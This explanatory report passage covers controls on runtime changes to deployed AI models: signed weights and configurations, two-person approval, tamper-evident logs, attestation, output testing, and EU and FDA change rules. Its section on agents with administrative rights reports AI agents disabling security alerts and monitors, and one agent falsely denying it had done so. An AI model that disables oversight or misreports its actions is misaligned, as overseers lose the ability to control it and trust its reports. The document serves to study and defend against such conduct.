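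vLLM's guide for Huawei's Ascend chips similarly warns operators not to expose the pause and resume commands to untrusted networks. The setting that prepares a server for reinforcement learning also enables these commands. Pausing ends every running request by default, so anyone who could reach the pause command could interrupt the whole service. Another setting allows a form of data exchange that the guide labels insecure and restricts to trusted environments. Data in such formats can carry code that the receiving program runs.

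An operator can test whether these warnings have been followed by sending the commands from outside the network without a key. Each command should fail.

### AI agents with administrative rights

AI agents, as well as employees, might now have the access needed to change a running model. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One disabled alerts to the security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages. The other removed a monitor and then falsely told the user that it had not.

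Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI could not satisfactorily explain their behaviour but thought it might be a harmless excess of persistence. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

The agents changed the software around a model, not its weights or masks, but an agent could make the same mistake with those. For example, an agent told to make a server faster might remove a mask that slows it down. A written instruction is therefore not enough to limit an agent's rights. The agent can propose a change and prepare the files, but it should not hold the administrator key, count as an approver or be able to edit the log. The operator should also use the server's record of what happened, since the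 agent's own account may be false.

### Approval by two people

Suppose that a company sells hospitals an assistant with a removable module on drug doses. After several wrong answers, the company wants to switch the module off for nurses, who often have to act on a dose at once, and leave it on for doctors, who check doses against another source. No weights change. A useful change record might contain the following:

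| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Dose module from on to off |
| Applies to | Requests from nurses' accounts |
| Weights | Digest of the files in use, unchanged |
| Running requests | End those from nurses at once |
| Cache | Add the profile to each cache label |
| Proposed by, approved by | Two named people |
| Start and review | 3 March, 14:05; review after seven days |

If the cache label did not include the profile, a nurse's request could reuse keys and values that the server had computed for a doctor's request with the dose module on.

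Under two-person approval, the server accepts this record only with valid signatures from both people. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two parties to authorise access to its model weights. Two-person approval stops a dishonest employee, or someone with one stolen key, from making a change alone. It also catches some mistakes. If each person misses one bad change in ten, two people who judge independently will both miss one in a hundred. The second approval adds much less if both people only read the same test report.

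Waiting for a second person is risky in an emergency, so a company might let one person switch a hazard off but require two to switch it on. However, switching something off can also be dangerous, since ablating some components makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. And switching something on may be urgent, as when a nurse needs to give a dose at night and no doctor is available. The company should decide in advance which switches one person may use alone, and have a second person review each use within a day.

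Someone also has to be responsible for the risk. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign all four and describe how they did so in their safety frameworks. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. For the hospital assistant, the manager who owns the risk of wrong doses could approve the switch, and someone in assurance who did not take part in the decision could later compare the record with what the server did.

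### Signed weights and configurations

A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. The signer computes a digest of the file and signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A large model consists of many files, so the signer usually lists all their digests and signs the list. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models this way.

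If the signing key is secure, a valid signature proves who approved a file's exact contents. A backdoored adapter can still have a valid signature, because signing doesn't test how the adapter behaves.

An old version's signature also stays valid after the company replaces that version. An attacker who cannot forge a signature may therefore still be able to load an old version that has the dangerous ability. To prevent this, the server can store the lowest version number it will accept, or require signatures that expire.

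A signature on the weights does not cover the switch settings. The hospital assistant's files, and therefore their signature, are the same whether the dose module is on or off. The company has to sign the configuration as well, including the table that assigns profiles to accounts. The server should check both signatures before it converts the weights, because the converted weights in chip memory have a different digest.

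### Logs that reveal tampering

Even if the server accepts only signed changes, someone could later delete the record of one. A tamper-evident log makes such a deletion visible by linking each entry to the one before it:

h(n) = hash(h(n−1), entry n)

Suppose entry 57 records that an employee turned on the virology module, and entry 58 that the employee turned it off. If the employee deletes both, the hash stored with entry 59 no longer matches the entries before it. But a person who controls the whole log could hide the deletion by recomputing every hash from that point on. The company can expose this by sending the latest hash to an outside party every hour. The employee would then have to make both changes and delete their entries before the next hash goes out.

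Auditors don't have to read the entire log to check one entry. If the company arranges the entries as the leaves of a tree in which each node holds the hash of the two below it, the number of hashes needed to prove that an entry belongs to the tree is about

log₂(number of entries)

For a million entries, that is 20. A hospital could check the record of its own change this way without seeing other customers' records.

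An outsider who holds a hash of the log can check that nobody has altered the old entries since they received it, but not that the entries were true or that every change was logged. An engineer who can reach the server without going through the gateway could make a change that is missing from a log that still passes this check. The program that applies a change should therefore write the log entry itself before the change takes effect, and should not apply the change if it fails to write the entry.

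### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets an outsider check what software a machine started with. A chip in the machine contains a private key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The chip computes a digest of the software that the machine loads at startup. The outsider sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the digest. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report.

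Such a report describes the machine at start-up, and a live change happens later. The attested software can close this gap by adding each change to a running digest, called a register, that the chip includes in its reports:

new register = hash(old register, digest of the change)

The auditor starts from the known first value, applies the change log's entries in order, and compares the result with the register in a fresh report. If someone has left an update out of the log, the two values differ. The comparison can therefore reveal omissions that an auditor could not find from the log alone, provided that the attested software offers no other way to change the model.

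If every request can have a different profile, recording each switch position in the register would produce millions of entries a day. It is more practical to record the table that assigns profiles to accounts, and add an entry only when the table changes. The auditor also has to read the attested program, or trust someone who has, to know that it follows the table.

Attestation's guarantee depends on the chip keeping its key secret, which is hard to ensure when the person under suspicion owns the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, uses a small device attached to a server's memory to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. It also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. The attack needs physical access, so attestation still protects well against a remote attacker, but it protects a regulator less well against a determined operator unless inspectors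 can also visit the data centre.

### Checking the answers from outside

Someone without access to the server can test whether its answers come from the stated model. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the tester can mix the answers together, repeatedly split them at random into two sets, and measure the difference each time. If almost no random split produces a difference as large as the original one, the service is probably running something else.

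*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied a statistical test of this kind to 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one of Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed from those of Meta's published weights. Compressed weights or a fault in the serving software can cause such differences, so the result does not show that any company deceived its customers.

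The method needs a trusted copy, so it works best for published weights. For a private model, the developer would have to give the tester supervised access to one. The method is also less sensitive to rare substitutions. If a service sends 1 per cent of requests to a different model, a tester needs 299 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching it even once, because

1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95

One answer is rarely enough to identify a model, so the real test would need many more.

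The test is even harder when profiles depend on the user, because a tester with a nurse's account can't see what doctors get. An auditor of the hospital assistant would need ordinary-looking accounts in both groups, and the company should not know which accounts these are, since it could give them special treatment. Even then, the auditor could learn from the answers only that the module seems to be off, not whether its weights are still on the server.

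### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, logging and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

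*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

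The EU postponed these rules in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline updated in October 2026).

Suppose the hospital assistant is a medical device in the high-risk group. If the first assessment covered both profiles, switching off the dose module for nurses is a planned change and needs no new assessment. If it covered only the full model, the need for a new assessment depends on how the assistant now responds to nurses. It may still meet the accuracy requirement if it tells them to consult a doctor, but it may not if it guesses. The assistant's purpose may also have changed, because the Act takes it from the provider's instructions and sales material. If these offered dose checks to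 nurses, the company has narrowed the purpose, and the definition does not distinguish narrowing from widening.

A company that switches off a hazard without having planned to could therefore need a new assessment, though it would not always have to start again. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the Commission's general guide to product rules does not require companies to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. His paper is for the think tank CERRE, and the project had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

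Providers can also reduce the burden by planning more changes at the start. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines how much work comes later. But a broad assessment also takes work, since a model with twenty modules has over a million profiles. The Act does not specify how many of them a provider must test before it can call them planned.

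It is also unclear who is responsible when a hospital uses the switch itself. A customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr discusses a personnel department that uses a menu supplied by the vendor to lower the cut-off for shortlisting applicants. This changes the system's risks without changing its code or training data, and he asks the Commission to clarify such cases. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines cover removing knowledge from a model and changing safety thresholds, both similar to switching off a module.

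Changing one system can also affect others that nobody has modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after surgery. A planned update improves the first program but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the alarms may get worse. Similarly, if a ward's medication software relied on the assistant's dose answers for nurses, switching off the module could disrupt that software.

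The Act includes disabling as a safety measure, but only for a whole system. Its definition of a recall includes "disabling the use of an AI system", and Article 20 lists disabling among the corrective actions for a system that breaks the rules. The Act has no term for disabling one part of a system for one group of users.

The rules on records are similarly general. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs. Paragraph 2 of *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these logs to help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A log of switch positions would serve that purpose, but the paragraph does not mention configurations, signatures or protection against tampering.

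The European Commission's *Article 43* makes a separate exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. A switch operated by a person involves no learning, so the company has to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned" instead.

### The EU guidelines on modified general-purpose models

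The assistant's underlying language model falls under different rules, because the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Here a company that modifies someone else's model needs to know whether it becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use training compute as an indicative test. The company becomes a provider if

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

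If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modification exceeds the limit only if it takes more than 10²⁵. Switching off the dose module takes no training, so the hospital company stays far below the limit, as it would if it switched on a virology module for every user. The test is easy to apply, but it measures training computation rather than danger, and runtime changes need almost none.

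The guidelines treat later work by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so a developer who switches a module on or off does not create a new model. The developer's existing duties continue, and for the most capable models these include assessing and reducing serious risks. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must also update their report on a model when a change seriously undermines their reasons for considering its risks acceptable. Giving the public access to a virology module might well do that. Neither text sets out how to treat a model that poses one level of risk when laboratories use it and another when everyone else does.

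### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed procedure for approving changes in advance. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without another submission.

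The FDA's guidance for AI devices, completed in December 2024, divides such a plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, including the results a changed version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another. The device must keep its intended use.

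The hospital company could put its switch into such a plan by describing the profile without the dose module, testing it on questions that nurses ask, and stating which results would trigger the change. Under the guidance, the company should also state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ, for example by clinical site or patient. This comes closer to covering a switch for some users than anything in the two EU texts. However, the guidance's examples concern where and on whom a device is used, so they do not neatly cover a hospital where doctors and nurses share one server but get different profiles.

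Without a plan, the company would have to judge whether the switch could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and perhaps apply for a new review. Under separate FDA rules for urgent action, a maker that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health generally has to report this within ten working days, so the company could switch off the module first and report afterwards. The rules for switching it back on are less clear. The module was disabled because it gave wrong doses, and the guidance on change plans does not explain whether restoring a part that the maker had disabled counts as undoing a correction or as a new change. A company can avoid this uncertainty by setting out in its original plan the conditions for switching the module back on.
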